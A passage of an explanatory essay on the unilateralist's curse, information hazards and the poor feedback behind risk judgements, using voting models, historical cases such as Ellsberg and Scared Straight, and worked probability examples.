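| Majority vote | 3.1% | 3.1% | Contact, and respect for the result |
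| Average of all estimates | 1.3% | 1.3% | An honest exchange of estimates |

The simplest way to cancel the curse is to let one person decide, however the group picks her. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of choosing the tallest member. She will make mistakes as often as anyone else, but the other four can no longer add theirs. However, nobody corrects her mistakes. If the Lisbon director happened to be the tallest of the five, she would still publish. Bostrom and colleagues doubt that many people would accept a rule that picks the decider arbitrarily.

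People more readily accept institutions they already have. Bostrom and colleagues suggest deferring to existing laws or customs wherever the curse would disappear if everyone did so. A national regulator, for example, can decide for all the laboratories in its country. But the cattle virus is in five countries, and if each director obeys her own regulator, the most optimistic of the five regulators decides. An institution may also be biased, and if everyone defers to it, its bias spreads to them all. If no suitable institution exists, a group can create a procedure, as American microbiologists did in 1974 when they paused a new kind of genetic research until they could discuss its safety.

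In a majority vote, each agent votes according to her own estimate, and everyone accepts the result. This amounts to acting on the middle estimate, so one extreme error cannot decide the outcome. In the directors' case the middle estimate is minus 2,500, and they would vote four to one against publishing. If the Lisbon director's error had been ten times as large, the vote would have been the same, but the average of the five estimates would have been plus 7,000, and a group that acted on the average would have published.

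A vote also helps when evidence is crude. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* recommends voting even for perfectly rational agents. In the example of fifteen agents with signals that are 75% accurate, rational agents acting separately made the wrong choice 30% of the time. A majority vote would be wrong less than 2% of the time.

One drawback is that a vote ignores how strongly people hold their views. If three directors think publication would save 500 lives and two think it would cause 10,000 deaths, the three win. The agents also have to find each other and vote before anyone acts, and those who lose have to comply while still believing that the group is making a mistake. Bostrom and colleagues defend this demand in their 2013 working paper, using an idea about legal authority from the philosopher Joseph Raz. A person has good reason to accept an authority if following its directives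 would serve her own aims better than following her own judgement. The Lisbon director wants fewer deaths, and accepting votes would lead to fewer over many such decisions.

If agents cannot communicate, each can imagine a vote and act only if she expects a majority in favour. If their predictions were perfect, this would work as well as a real vote. But an agent who knows only her own estimate will guess that the others' estimates are scattered around a value near hers, so she will expect most of them to agree with her. If all five agents reason this way, they behave like naive agents, and the risk returns to 57.8%. Bostrom and colleagues claim only that imagined votes would help somewhat, provided that the most optimistic agents realise they are optimistic. To realise this, an agent needs outside evidence, such as a record of making more optimistic forecasts than her colleagues, or the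 fact that several others could have published long ago and have not.

### Who votes, and who will not be bound

Bostrom and colleagues start by giving a vote to everyone able to act, mainly because such people are relatively easy to identify. But this excludes sceptics who chose never to acquire the ability, which can greatly affect a vote. Suppose the five most sceptical of ten laboratories have dropped out, and the opinions that led them to do so would also determine their votes. The remaining five will wrongly approve an initiative worth −1 about 20% of the time, compared with about 0.2% if all ten voted.

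There is also a moral argument for a wider vote. Bostrom and colleagues imagine that two of the three agents able to act are in favour, while almost all of the millions of people affected are against. Few would think that the two should settle the matter. When the decision concerns dangerous knowledge, though, a wider vote would mean sharing that knowledge with the voters. Including competent people who once declined to do the work might be a reasonable compromise, since they already understand the subject and leaving them out skews the vote.

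In another example from Bostrom and colleagues, five nations can each carry out a project that would alter the global climate. Four agree to hold a vote and respect the result. The fifth wants to vote too but intends to go ahead whatever the others decide. Bostrom and colleagues see a case for excluding it from the vote, because only the other four are giving up some of their freedom. Exclusion might also encourage nations to accept the results of votes.

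Excluding the fifth nation from the vote does not reduce the immediate danger, however. If that nation follows its own estimate, the chance that somebody wrongly undertakes a project worth −1 is about 17% whether or not it votes, compared with 3.1% when all five respect the result. The chance is the same because the fifth nation acts whenever it favours the project, and when it does not, approval requires three of the other four votes with or without its participation.

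Any of the other four could also change its mind after losing. *Does the grand coalition form?* (2026), a study of how parties form and leave agreements, notes that agreements between sovereign parties almost always let any party withdraw. Assuming that a party needs everyone's consent to leave means assuming there is an outside enforcer, such as an international court. Without one, a vote among nations works only as long as the losers respect it.

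### Dissenters who were right

Bostrom and colleagues, who proposed the principle, also raise the most awkward objection to it. They concede that much of what people now regard as progress began with individuals whose contemporaries opposed them, so the world might be worse off if everyone had always followed the principle. In the working paper they give the example of Galileo, who under the principle seems to have had a duty to obey the Catholic Church and stop promoting the theory that the Earth goes round the Sun. They call this implication embarrassing, but add that Galileo may not have been in a true unilateralist situation, since it is unclear how many others could have done what he did, or whether everyone involved was trying to serve the common good.

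One reply is that successful dissenters may have been rarer than harmful ones but more spectacular, and so better remembered. Another is that strong pressures to obey once kept people from acting alone. If so, the curse may have pushed independent action closer to the right level. The working paper also considers luck. Many separate bets on innovation would be unlikely to pay off by chance, but if their outcomes were correlated, they amounted to one large bet, which could have paid off even if it was unwise.

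These explanations have different consequences for people deciding now. If past dissenters were lucky, everyone should adopt the principle today. If the curse offset too much obedience, adopting the principle could do harm wherever people are still too obedient, because it would correct one bias and leave the other. Bostrom and colleagues suspect that scientists are no longer too obedient, because science now rewards originality with prizes and honours, but they don't measure this. Experiments on acting alone settle little, because participants don't risk prison or their careers.

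Daniel Ellsberg, an American analyst with access to a secret government study of the Vietnam War, the Pentagon Papers, risked both when he leaked it to the press. Bostrom and colleagues presume that most people with the same access thought a leak would do harm, so an imagined vote among them would have gone against him. They answer that a wider electorate, including the public, might have supported him. That may be true, but it makes the principle easy to evade, because someone who can choose which voters to imagine can usually find a majority. The Lisbon director, for example, could imagine a vote among vaccine makers.

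The history provides a better defence, because Ellsberg approached Congress and the White House before he went to the press. In *Pentagon Papers*, an account on his website, Ellsberg says he began photocopying the 7,000 pages in October 1969 and started giving them to Senator William Fulbright in November. Fulbright chaired the Senate Foreign Relations Committee and could have released them in hearings. According to a timeline by the documentary series POV, Ellsberg gave copies to members of Congress over the next 20 months, and none of them made the papers public. The website Famous Trials says that in August 1970 he also urged Henry Kissinger, the president's national security adviser, to read the study and reconsider the war. He turned to the *New York Times* only in 1971. UMass Amherst's *Wouldn't you go to prison to help end this war?* says reporters then studied the papers for two months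 while the newspaper's leaders debated whether to publish. The first article appeared on June 13.

Ellsberg had therefore tried people with more authority than he had, and when he did go to the press, editors examined the material before anyone published it. The silence he met was also poor evidence that publication would do harm. By Ellsberg's account, Fulbright held back because he feared reprisals from the government, and an aide named Jones even suggested giving the study to the *New York Times*. An agent should lower her estimate in response to other people's inaction only if they held back because they judged the act harmful, since frightened people may stay silent even when they think the act would do good.

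### Whether people already conform too much

In *The unilateralist's "curse" is mostly good*, Hornbein (2020) argues that fear of acting alone is normal. People copy those around them, stay loyal to friends and factions, and withhold money and promotion from dissenters or even imprison them. Finding a better way to do something is also hard. A general principle of conformity would add another obstacle, and Hornbein thinks the benefits of independent action far outweigh the harms in most areas. Where the danger is real, as with weapons technology, he holds that people already understand the harms and that altruists acting alone are a minor factor. He therefore concludes that opponents of an act should argue from the specific harm it would do.

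Freitas-Groff's *Is Instinctive Conformism an Actually Rational?* raises a similar worry from a more sympathetic position. People's instinct to conform may already roughly correct for the curse, in which case anyone who also followed the principle deliberately would correct for it twice.

Both are right that the proper amount of correction depends on how much people already conform. The principle allows for this in theory, since it calls for only as much caution as is needed to offset the curse, but nobody can measure how much people already conform in a real case. Hornbein's demand for specific arguments is also reasonable, because people can invoke the curse to stop anything they dislike. But it would not have helped the Lisbon director, who knew exactly what the harm was and misjudged how likely it was. Hornbein also asserts that well-meaning people are a minor source of danger in weapons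 research, but gives no evidence for this factual claim.

He does list people who did great good by acting independently, including Stanislav Petrov, Oskar Schindler, Ignaz Semmelweis and Harriet Tubman. The list cannot show how often such people are right, because nobody keeps a matching list of failures. It does help show when acting alone makes sense, because most of these people were in situations that the model of the curse doesn't cover.

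### Groupthink and shared error

Votes and averages depend on independent judgement. Members of a group that prizes agreement may copy a leader or hide their doubts, and then a large majority is very little evidence. A reader's comment under Hornbein's post imagines a population in which 90% of people take their opinion from the same guru, while the dissenting 10% follow many different teachers and still agree with each other. The guru's view looks like a consensus and the dissenters look like mavericks, but the dissenters' agreement may be the better evidence.

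In the model, a majority vote gives less protection when agents' errors are correlated. With five agents and a true value of −1, the vote wrongly approves the initiative 3.1% of the time if errors are independent. This rises to about 11% if half of the variance in each agent's error comes from a common source, and to 15.9% if all five make exactly the same error. In that last case, every other rule that relies on their unadjusted estimates also fails 15.9% of the time. A vote is still no worse than one decider, but it gives people far more confidence than is justified.

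This means that discussion before a vote can both correct errors, by spreading facts that only one member knew, and spread one persuasive member's mistake to everyone. The slogan "comply in action, defy in thought" partly addresses this problem. If dissenters keep forming and stating their own views, the group has independent judgements to combine. But a group that punishes dissent as disloyalty will lose those views, even if it only wanted restraint in action.

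Conformity can also make a harmful group more effective. The working paper gives the example of a criminal cartel that any of several mafia bosses could wreck by withdrawing. If each boss thought he was serving the common good and deferred to the rest, the cartel would last longer, and everyone else would be worse off.

### Armstrong's reply

The institutions Armstrong relies on to catch bad initiatives can work even when people aren't perfectly rational. They adapt after things go wrong, and many set biased people against each other. Lawyers argue for one side, companies push their own products, and academics defend their own theories, yet the results can be good. Armstrong finds it hard to believe that a single city would start altering the global climate over everyone else's objections, even if it could afford to, because governments are used to settling such matters through long negotiations.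 These negotiations were designed to get countries to cooperate, but they also make countries compare their estimates.

Armstrong's exceptions are tail risks, under-regulated areas and new technologies. A tail risk is a small chance of an extreme disaster, and such disasters are too rare for institutions to have learned from them. Researchers who faced criticism over risky flu experiments, for example, relied on internal reviews and on reviewers with similar priorities. Armstrong sees no reason to think these tools, which scientists developed for ordinary research, work for extreme risks. Under-regulated areas include those where companies have gained influence over their regulators, and there he puts the responsibility back on the companies and designers.

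How seriously developers of a new technology should take the curse depends largely on whether anyone could reverse a mistake. If a small firm releases a harmful product, regulators will probably restrict it later. Armstrong thinks a large technology company should take the curse seriously before releasing a product, because it can reach so many people at once that the product may become too popular to restrict. He regards future AI as an example of all three exceptions.

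The exceptions cover most of the catastrophic risks for which people invoke the unilateralist's curse, so Armstrong would give much the same advice about those risks as Bostrom and colleagues.

### When acting alone is justified

Acting alone is easiest to defend when the act is reversible. Suppose an initiative would save 2,000 lives if it succeeded and cause 2,000 deaths if it failed. It would be worth trying only if the chance of success were above 50%. If someone could notice a failure early and stop the initiative after 100 deaths, the chance would only have to be above about 5%. Semmelweis, who made doctors in a Viennese maternity ward disinfect their hands in the 1840s, could have ended the practice on any day if more patients had died. Publishing a dangerous finding is harder to defend because it can't be undone.

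The case for deference also weakens when the group does not share the agent's values. The model treats disagreement as error in judging a common good. Schindler, who saved Jews from the Nazis, and Tubman, who led people out of slavery, disagreed with their opponents about values, so averaging their views with those of Nazis or slaveholders would not have brought them closer to the truth. But different values do not make an act right. Someone who cares less about foreigners than her colleagues do might release something dangerous for that reason.

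Members of a corrupt or captured group may claim to share the agent's values but vote in their own interests, so their votes are weak evidence about the merits. A commenter on Hornbein's post makes this point about Ellsberg, noting that many of those who kept quiet had taken part in what the Pentagon Papers revealed. But people readily think the worst of those who disagree with them. Defenders of the equal weight view have a useful safeguard, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls independence: a reason to discount someone's opinion has to come from something other than the disagreement itself. Money from an interested company or a record of hiding bad results would qualify, but a vote against the agent would not. It also matters which way the group errs. A captured regulator is likely to permit too much, so a designer who distrusts it has more reason to hold back.

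In an emergency there may be no time to consult anyone. Petrov was the Soviet officer on duty in 1983 when a warning system signalled that American missiles were on their way. He correctly judged it a false alarm and reported it as one. He had only minutes, and waiting for a vote would also have had consequences. He was also holding back a step towards an irreversible act rather than taking one. Where people can foresee an emergency, they can choose in advance who will decide, and a rule that looked arbitrary in the case of the tallest director becomes sensible.

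The last good reason is evidence that the others lack. Philosophers who defend standing firm in a disagreement sometimes appeal to private evidence, such as an insight or experience that a person cannot fully convey. The philosopher Richard Feldman replies that the other side can make the same appeal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts an example in which two people with equally good eyesight look out at the same courtyard. One seems to see the dean and the other sees nobody. Neither can fully convey her experience to the other, and neither has any reason to think her own is better evidence.

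An agent therefore needs a specific reason to think her evidence is stronger, and should share that evidence before acting if she safely can. In the model, stronger evidence means smaller errors, and the best average gives more weight to more accurate estimates. Leaving priors aside, the Lisbon director's plus 3,000 would outweigh her colleagues' four estimates only if her typical error were less than half of theirs.

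## How true information can cause harm

An agent often can't safely share her evidence when the evidence is a dangerous finding. The risk of sharing it depends on what harm it could cause, who could use it and how soon they would discover it anyway.

Bostrom's definition covers "the dissemination or the potential dissemination" of true information, so an unpublished result is already a hazard if someone could steal it or accidentally reveal it. His long list of such hazards ranges from hydrogen bombs to spoiled film endings. Five of his categories matter most for catastrophic risk.

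### Data, ideas, attention, templates and signals

A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or the combination to a bank vault.

An idea hazard is a general idea that can cause harm even without details, because a capable person can work them out. One example was the idea of making a bomb from nuclear fission. Proof that something is possible may be enough, since a rival then knows the effort won't be wasted. Similarly, a student who hears that a classmate has solved a puzzle is less likely to give up on it.

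An attention hazard can arise even when the information is already public. Someone who wants to do harm has countless options, most of them useless, and could skip the search if he had a list of the ones experts fear. Trying to suppress information can also draw attention to it. *Spycatcher*, a former British intelligence officer's memoir that Bostrom calls rather dull, became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

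A template hazard comes from an example that people copy, sometimes without noticing. Bostrom mentions bad role models, and competitors imitating how a firm organises its work. Similarly, if a laboratory became famous for a reckless experiment, younger scientists might follow its example to build their own careers.

A signalling hazard comes from what an act reveals about the person who does it. Some subjects attract cranks, so serious researchers avoid them to protect their reputations, and important questions go unstudied. Secrecy would not reduce this hazard, and could make it worse by hiding serious work.

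A single paper can create several of these hazards. If the Lisbon director published her result, the sequence of the altered cattle virus would be a data hazard, and the news that such a small change is enough would be an idea hazard. Press coverage would add an attention hazard. Deleting the sequence from the paper would address only the data hazard.

### What the term does not mean

An information hazard can harm people who never learn the information. Most victims of an engineered pandemic, for example, would never have heard of the research behind it. Some people use the term only for knowledge that harms whoever learns it, as a spoiler does. Convergence Analysis suggests calling these cases "knowledge hazards" and points out that they are only a subset of information hazards.

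The restriction to true information can be hard to apply because researchers may have to decide what to disclose before they know whether a finding is true. For example, the botulinum researchers withheld a sequence because of a finding that later tests contradicted.

The term "information hazard" also does not settle what anyone should do, because it indicates little about how serious the danger is. In *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity*, written for the research organisation RAND, Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues (2025) therefore define a narrower class of "information hazards of concern". This class covers information that someone could misuse with little or no modification to pose a significant threat to, for example, public health, agriculture or national security. Before recommending anything, Atanda and colleagues rate both the probability and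 the impact of misuse on five-point scales.

Bostrom thinks that in many cases "the best response" to an information hazard "is no response". The benefits of information may be so great that people produce too little of it, even allowing for the hazards. Where a response is needed, a funder could simply invest less in a line of research. Sometimes the danger comes from partial information, and the remedy is to supply the rest. Bostrom adds that perhaps the strongest argument for an uncompromising commitment to free inquiry is that convenient exceptions could weaken fragile norms of truthfulness, a risk he counts as an information hazard.

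### Estimating the hazard

Lewis and colleagues first consider how much a finding adds to what is already widely available. Many harmful projects need several pieces of information, and the hardest piece to discover is the most hazardous. Suppose an attacker needs three pieces and has a 50% chance of working out each of the first two but only a 2% chance of working out the third. His chance of getting all three is 0.5%. Publishing one of the easy pieces would raise it to 1%, while publishing the hard piece would raise it to 25%. If the easy pieces were already public, publishing the hard one would raise his chance from 2% to 100%.

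The hardest piece to obtain may be a technique with many uses, or tacit knowledge, rather than an experimental result. Tacit knowledge is the practical skill that scientists learn at the bench and seldom write down. Information can also substitute for other resources. For instance, an attacker who is short of skilled staff gains most from a method that needs fewer of them.

The danger also depends on who can use the information. Even with perfect knowledge, only something like a state can build a nuclear weapon, while one person could exploit a flaw in a bank's software. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, argue that publication most helps people in a "Goldilocks zone" of ability, who are skilled enough to apply a finding but not to discover it. Less skilled people can't use the finding, and more skilled people would get it anyway. The width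 of the zone depends on what the researcher releases. A deep insight helps experts who narrowly missed it, and ready-made code helps beginners.

Lewis and colleagues conclude that if the only likely attackers are a few sophisticated groups, researchers can share an easily discovered finding widely, because those groups probably have it or will soon rediscover it independently. If there are many unsophisticated attackers, even an easily discovered finding may be worth withholding, because many of them would never discover it alone. The five laboratories found the change to the cattle virus within a few months of each other, so a sixth group of similar ability would probably find it soon. Their speed is much weaker evidence of how long a small terrorist cell would take, unless a more capable group shared the result with it.

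Researchers often defend publication by saying that another team will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe reject this defence and think a researcher should ask what decision she would want the whole field to make, because if all five directors published in the belief that one of the others certainly would, they would make their own prediction true. The defence is stronger when the other team has already published. If the same details from Osaka were already in print, the Lisbon director would achieve little by staying silent, except to avoid drawing more attention to them.

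Estimates of how hazardous information is go out of date as technology improves. In 2004 the US National Academies recommended making the genetic sequences of pathogens public. One of the eleven biosecurity specialists in 80,000 Hours' *Anonymous answers* on information hazards thinks this is no longer right, because making DNA from a published sequence has become much easier. Lewis and colleagues therefore advise researchers to forecast how hazardous information may become, as well as assess how hazardous it is now. They also treat uncertainty as a reason for caution, because they think underestimating a hazard usually does more harm than overestimating it. That is plausible when the possible harm is catastrophic, but needlessly withholding a finding can also lead to deaths.

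These harms have to be weighed against how much a finding helps defenders, who may already know it or be unable to act on it. Programmers can often repair a software flaw within weeks and send the repair to users automatically, but physical systems are harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher published a weakness in the master-key systems of large buildings, and the only complete remedy was to stop using master keys, which meant changing locks building by building. Some knowledge has hardly any defensive use. Shevlane and Dafoe note that the design of a uranium centrifuge does not help anyone build a better bunker.

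Habits that work in one field can therefore be dangerous in another. Computer security researchers commonly publish full details of a flaw after giving the manufacturer time to fix it. In *Biosecurity Culture, Computer Security Culture*, jefftk (2023), a software engineer who moved into biosecurity, considers this good practice for software, with a delay of perhaps 90 days, but bad practice for biology.

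Lewis and colleagues argue that how widely to share a finding depends on who might use it as well as on its content. They reject the usual single scale from openness to secrecy, on which more dangerous findings belong nearer the secret end. Both openness and secrecy can backfire. When Western powers publicly renounced biological weapons in the Geneva Protocol of 1925, Japan inferred that they thought the weapons useful and began to develop its own. Sharing more can also reduce one threat while increasing another. Publishing the influenza experiments could help an attacker, but withholding them could leave health officials less able to recognise a dangerous natural strain. The directors face the same conflict over the cattle virus. A single scale also leaves out the choice of audience. A researcher can give the details only to people whose identity and purpose have been checked, or publish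 a result without pointing out how to misuse it.

### Three ways to handle a flaw

Suppose an engineer discovers a flaw in the software that controls a country's water supply. Attackers will find it on their own in 24 months. Defenders need 12 months to build and install a repair, and will start as soon as they hear of the flaw. The period of danger is the time when attackers know about the flaw and the repair is not yet in place.

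If the engineer publishes now, the danger lasts from today until month 12. If she tells nobody, attackers find the flaw in month 24, the defenders learn of it from the first attack, and the danger lasts until month 36. If she tells only the defenders and nobody leaks, they finish their work a year before attackers find the flaw, so there is no danger. An immediate leak would create 12 months of danger, so a 20% chance of one means an expected 2.4 months. A leak halfway through the work would create only six months.

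The table shows how the expected months of danger change with the two deadlines.

| Attackers find it in | Repair takes | Publish now | Tell nobody | Tell defenders, no leak | Tell defenders, 20% chance of immediate leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 12 months | 12 | 12 | 0 | 2.4 |
| 24 months | 36 months | 36 | 36 | 12 | 16.8 |
| 1 month | 12 months | 12 | 12 | 11 | 11.2 |

Telling the defenders is best in every row, but it gains very little when attackers are about to find the flaw anyway. Publishing could be better in that case, because it may bring in more people to help. If publishing cut the repair time from 12 months to eight, it would be better than telling the defenders in the bottom row. In the top row, the chance of an immediate leak would also have to be above two-thirds.

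Publishing and telling nobody look equally bad in the table, but publishing exposes the water supply to everyone in the Goldilocks zone at once, while telling nobody exposes it only to people who can find the flaw themselves. Telling nobody also gives the defenders time to find the flaw. If they had a 50% chance of finding it within the first year, the expected danger from telling nobody would fall to six months. But attackers who find a flaw may exploit it quietly for years before any defender notices.

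If no repair is possible, telling the defenders only adds a risk of leaks, so the engineer does best to tell nobody. This at least delays the danger by two years.

In practice she won't know the deadlines. Suppose attackers are equally likely to find the flaw in month 6 or month 42, which still averages 24 months. Even without a leak, telling the defenders now leaves an expected three months of danger, because half the time the attackers find the flaw six months before the repair. She would miss this danger if she planned around the average date.

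### The price of asking for advice

Someone has to know about the flaw in order to repair it, and anyone who knows could leak it. If each of N people has a 2% chance of leaking, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of them does is:

1 − 0.98ᴺ

For 10 people this is about 18%, and for 50 it is about 64%. The formula has the same form as the one for the unilateralist's curse because one person is enough in both cases.

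Consulting others therefore makes a misjudgement less likely but a leak more likely. Suppose only one researcher has a finding, and publishing it would have a value of −1 in the model of the curse. She averages her own estimate of that value with those of her advisers and publishes if the result is positive. The finding becomes public if the average is mistakenly positive or if an adviser leaks it.

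| Advisers | Wrong decision to publish | Leak | Finding gets out either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.9% | 0% | 15.9% |
| 1 | 7.9% | 2.0% | 9.7% |
| 2 | 4.2% | 4.0% | 8.0% |
| 4 | 1.3% | 7.8% | 8.9% |
| 9 | 0.1% | 16.6% | 16.7% |

She does best with two or three advisers, and asking nine is slightly worse than asking nobody. The safest people to ask are those who already have the finding, because she reveals nothing new by asking them.

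The 2% figure is only an illustration, and real rates are hard to measure. *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016) estimated them from three secrets that insiders exposed: the US National Security Agency's mass surveillance programme, the Tuskegee study that left men with syphilis untreated, and faulty forensic work at the FBI. The estimates range from about 4 in a million to 2.5 in 10,000 per person per year. At the highest rate, the chance that at least one of 50 people would expose a secret within a year is only about 1.2%.

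But Grimes deliberately chose assumptions that made secrets look easier to keep. He counted all 30,000 employees of the National Security Agency as knowing about the surveillance, when far fewer probably did. He also studied leaks that made a secret public, while a dangerous finding could reach an attacker through one careless conversation that nobody hears about. On the other hand, his choice of cases biases his estimate towards leaks, because he studied only three secrets, all of which came out.

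Leaks may not be independent either. If ten advisers keep the finding on one shared server, a single break-in exposes it. In *On Securing Potentially Dangerous Virology Research*, the security specialist Schneier doubts that anyone can protect research data on computers well enough to keep it secret, and he does not expect deleting details or imposing export controls to solve the problem. His argument is strongest against plans that need a secret to last indefinitely, so it applies less to the water supply example, where the defenders need only 12 months.

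### The case against secrecy

Secrecy can slow down the people responsible for protection. Companies that make DNA to order have to judge whether a customer's sequence is dangerous, but one expert interviewed by 80,000 Hours says the government gives them only some of the sequences it considers dangerous. The expert thinks this is probably the best argument against worrying about information hazards, since the companies can't stop an order they don't recognise as dangerous. However, a complete list would itself be an attention hazard, and sharing it with more companies would mean more people who might leak it. Whether to share it depends on how many dangerous orders the companies would otherwise miss, and the expert gives no figure for this.

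Conversation can also stop dangerous work before it starts. In a post on biological information hazards, Crawford, Adamson and Ladish recall a graduate student in the early 1970s who mentioned her laboratory's plan to use a virus to carry bacterial DNA into mammalian cells. Another scientist heard about the plan and reminded her supervisor, Paul Berg, that the virus caused tumours in small animals. Until then the laboratory had not fully thought through the danger. The story supports talking to informed colleagues, and the warning reached Berg without a public announcement.

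A more serious objection is that secrecy protects mistakes. Another of the experts says that a few people in biosecurity have gained a great deal of influence through secrets that they can't share. Where the expert is able to check these people's reasoning, they make too many errors to deserve such trust, and where the expert can't check it, there are probably severe mistakes that nobody can point out. *How can we improve Infohazard Governance in EA Biosecurity?*, a post about biosecurity work in the effective altruism movement, describes the effect on newcomers, who defer to senior colleagues and concentrate on a short list of approved ideas. ("EA" stands for effective altruism, which tries to find the most effective ways of doing good.)

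One item on that list is a stockpile of advanced protective equipment. According to the post's calculations, powered respirators for 1% of the world's population would cost 40 billion dollars, before storage, and last about five years. Advocates would need to show that an extreme pandemic is likely enough to justify the expense, but they don't want to publish the details that would persuade a sceptic. A commenter replies that advocates can defend most such policies by pointing to natural pandemics and laboratory accidents, without discussing deliberate attacks. That works as an argument for having a stockpile, but less well for deciding how large it should be, because a government preparing for a smaller threat will buy less.

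Experts disagree most about whether warnings inspire attackers. One expert interviewed by 80,000 Hours argues that anyone able to exploit a vulnerability can already read the scientific literature, and that anyone else would struggle to use the idea. This overlooks people who have the skill but not the idea. It also conflicts with a case reported by Lewis and colleagues, in which American concern about bioterrorism prompted Al-Qaeda to start a biological weapons programme. Another expert thinks the style of a warning matters more than its subject. Stories about a lone attacker who kills a billion people from a garage are exciting, whereas an honest account of the years of work, the expense and the likelihood of arrest would put most people off. A third would inform only the policymakers and specialists who need to know, and thinks biosecurity should never become a mass movement. The last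 two proposals are compatible, since officials can receive the details while the public hears a sober account of the difficulties.

Finally, people can use the term "information hazard" to avoid criticism. Crawford and colleagues complain that calling "Info hazard!" ends discussions even when the information is already available, and that nobody can ask for the reasons because they may be hazardous too. Bostrom cites the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz, who argued that access to secrets brings status within secretive organisations, so insiders have a motive to see danger in publication. Bostrom adds that policies restricting information have often served special interests, and that outsiders are right to be sceptical.

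Gregory Lewis, lead author of *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, replied to Crawford and colleagues that information hazards are often not the main reason biosecurity specialists are discreet. They work with governments and other powerful institutions on politically sensitive subjects, and a clumsy public remark can lose an ally or discredit a good proposal. A grantmaker who commented on the post about governance similarly attributed some of the field's opacity to lack of time, relations with donors and public relations. If they are right, people could give the real reasons for much of their silence without revealing anything hazardous.

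## Why experience corrects these judgements so little

Specialists who decide whether to publish a finding or keep it to themselves rarely learn whether they chose well. People in many other jobs do get this feedback, and their judgement improves with practice. Kahneman and Klein tried to identify those jobs in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009). Klein had spent much of his career studying experts with good hunches, such as fire commanders who could tell that a house was about to collapse, while Kahneman had spent much of his showing that professionals' hunches were often wrong. They expected to disagree but mostly agreed.

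Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein concluded that skilled intuition requires valid cues, meaning signs that reliably go with what happens next, and long practice with quick, clear feedback to learn them. Nurses in neonatal intensive care have both, and some can detect a dangerous infection before a blood test does. Both are missing when people forecast politics years ahead, and the psychologist Philip Tetlock found that experienced experts' long-range forecasts were no better than those of untrained newspaper readers.

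Many professionals are skilled in only part of their work. After twenty years of laboratory work, the Lisbon director is probably good at predicting whether an experiment will succeed, because she finds out within weeks. She has had no practice at predicting whether a stranger will use a paper to make a weapon. She may feel equally sure of both judgements, but Kahneman and Klein warn that confidence is a poor guide to skill, because a lucky guess feels the same as a trained perception.

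People can also learn the wrong lesson from experience. Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer (2015), in *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments*, call an environment kind if feedback is accurate and plentiful, and wicked if it is poor, misleading or missing. Their example of a wicked one is a New York hospital in the early twentieth century, where a physician became famous for spotting typhoid before other symptoms appeared. He did it by feeling patients' tongues, but his hands gave them typhoid, so each new case strengthened his confidence in his diagnoses.

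### What decision-makers never see

The worst catastrophes can happen at most once. Engineers learned to build safer aircraft by studying crashes, but after human extinction nobody would be left to study what happened and revise estimates of the risk.

Disasters that people avert are invisible too. If no attack follows, the Lisbon director can take that as support for whatever she did, whether she published the paper or withheld it. If withholding it prevented a vaccine from being developed, she would never see that loss. 80,000 Hours gives a smaller example, in which a medical student says he knows first aid and treats an injured pedestrian, so a passer-by who was about to call an ambulance puts her phone away. Everyone sees the student helping, but not the better care the patient would otherwise have had.

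Some feedback in this field resembles the typhoid doctor's. An expert whose public warning gave an attacker the idea would probably feel vindicated by the attack.

### A harm that trials could find

The crime prevention programme Scared Straight shows that detecting a well-meant mistake can require a comparison group. In the 1970s, prisoners serving life sentences in New Jersey began giving teenagers at risk of offending a frightening account of prison. According to a 1979 television documentary, 16 of 17 participants stayed out of trouble for the next three months. More than 30 other jurisdictions copied the programme. But Petrosino, Turpin-Petrosino and colleagues (2013) point out in *Scared Straight and Other Juvenile Awareness Programs for Preventing Juvenile Delinquency* that the documentary had no comparison group, so it could not show how many of the 17 would have stayed out of trouble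 anyway.

Randomised trials could show that Scared Straight programmes made teenagers more likely to offend. In the New Jersey trial, published in 1982, participants were more likely to be arrested than teenagers who had not taken part. *'Scared Straight' and other juvenile awareness programs for preventing juvenile delinquency* (2013) is a review for Cochrane, a network that assesses medical and social research. It covers nine trials with 946 young people and combines data from seven of them. The programmes multiplied the odds of offending by 1.68, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.20 to 2.36. If 30% of untreated teenagers would have offended, that means about 42% of participants did.

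Researchers found this harm because offending was common, happened soon and left official records. A trial needs about 250 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 30% to 42%. If the outcome occurred in only one case in a thousand, a trial would need about 45,000 cases in each group to detect a 68% increase. Nobody could or should publish 45,000 dangerous papers to see what happened.

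Good feedback makes correction possible but does not guarantee it. Even clear evidence did not end the programmes. Illinois passed a law in 2003 requiring Chicago schools to set up prison tours for at-risk pupils, and *Beyond Scared Straight* later became the most popular series in its television channel's history.

### What a clean record is worth

Suppose a dangerous technology has existed for 30 years without causing a catastrophe. If the risk had been 10% a year throughout, the chance of such a record would be 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. At 9.5% a year, it would be 5%. By the usual standard of 95% confidence, the record rules out only risks above roughly 10% a year. Dividing three by the number of years without a catastrophe gives roughly this limit. Showing that the risk is below 0.1% a year would take about 3,000 years without a catastrophe.

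A clean record is also weak evidence for one estimate over another. The chance of 50 years without an event is 95.1% if the annual risk is 0.1%, and 60.5% if it is 1%, so the record favours the lower risk by only about 1.6 to 1. Someone who began by thinking the two equally likely should now be 61% confident in the lower one. It would take about 330 clean years to favour it by 20 to 1, and the technology would have changed long before then.

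The directors would learn even less from a single paper. The Lisbon director puts the chance of an attack at one in two thousand, and her colleagues put it at one in a thousand. If she publishes and no attack follows, the result favours her estimate by 1.0005 to 1. About 6,000 such papers would have to appear without an attack before the evidence favoured her estimate by 20 to 1. An attack would favour her colleagues' estimate by only 2 to 1, which would not settle the argument either.

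### Whether survival distorts the record

The record of natural disasters covers millions of years, but it cannot include a catastrophe that ended life on Earth, because nobody would be here to find it. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that people who rely on observed frequencies therefore systematically underestimate the probability of catastrophes that destroy observers, such as large asteroid impacts and supervolcanic eruptions.

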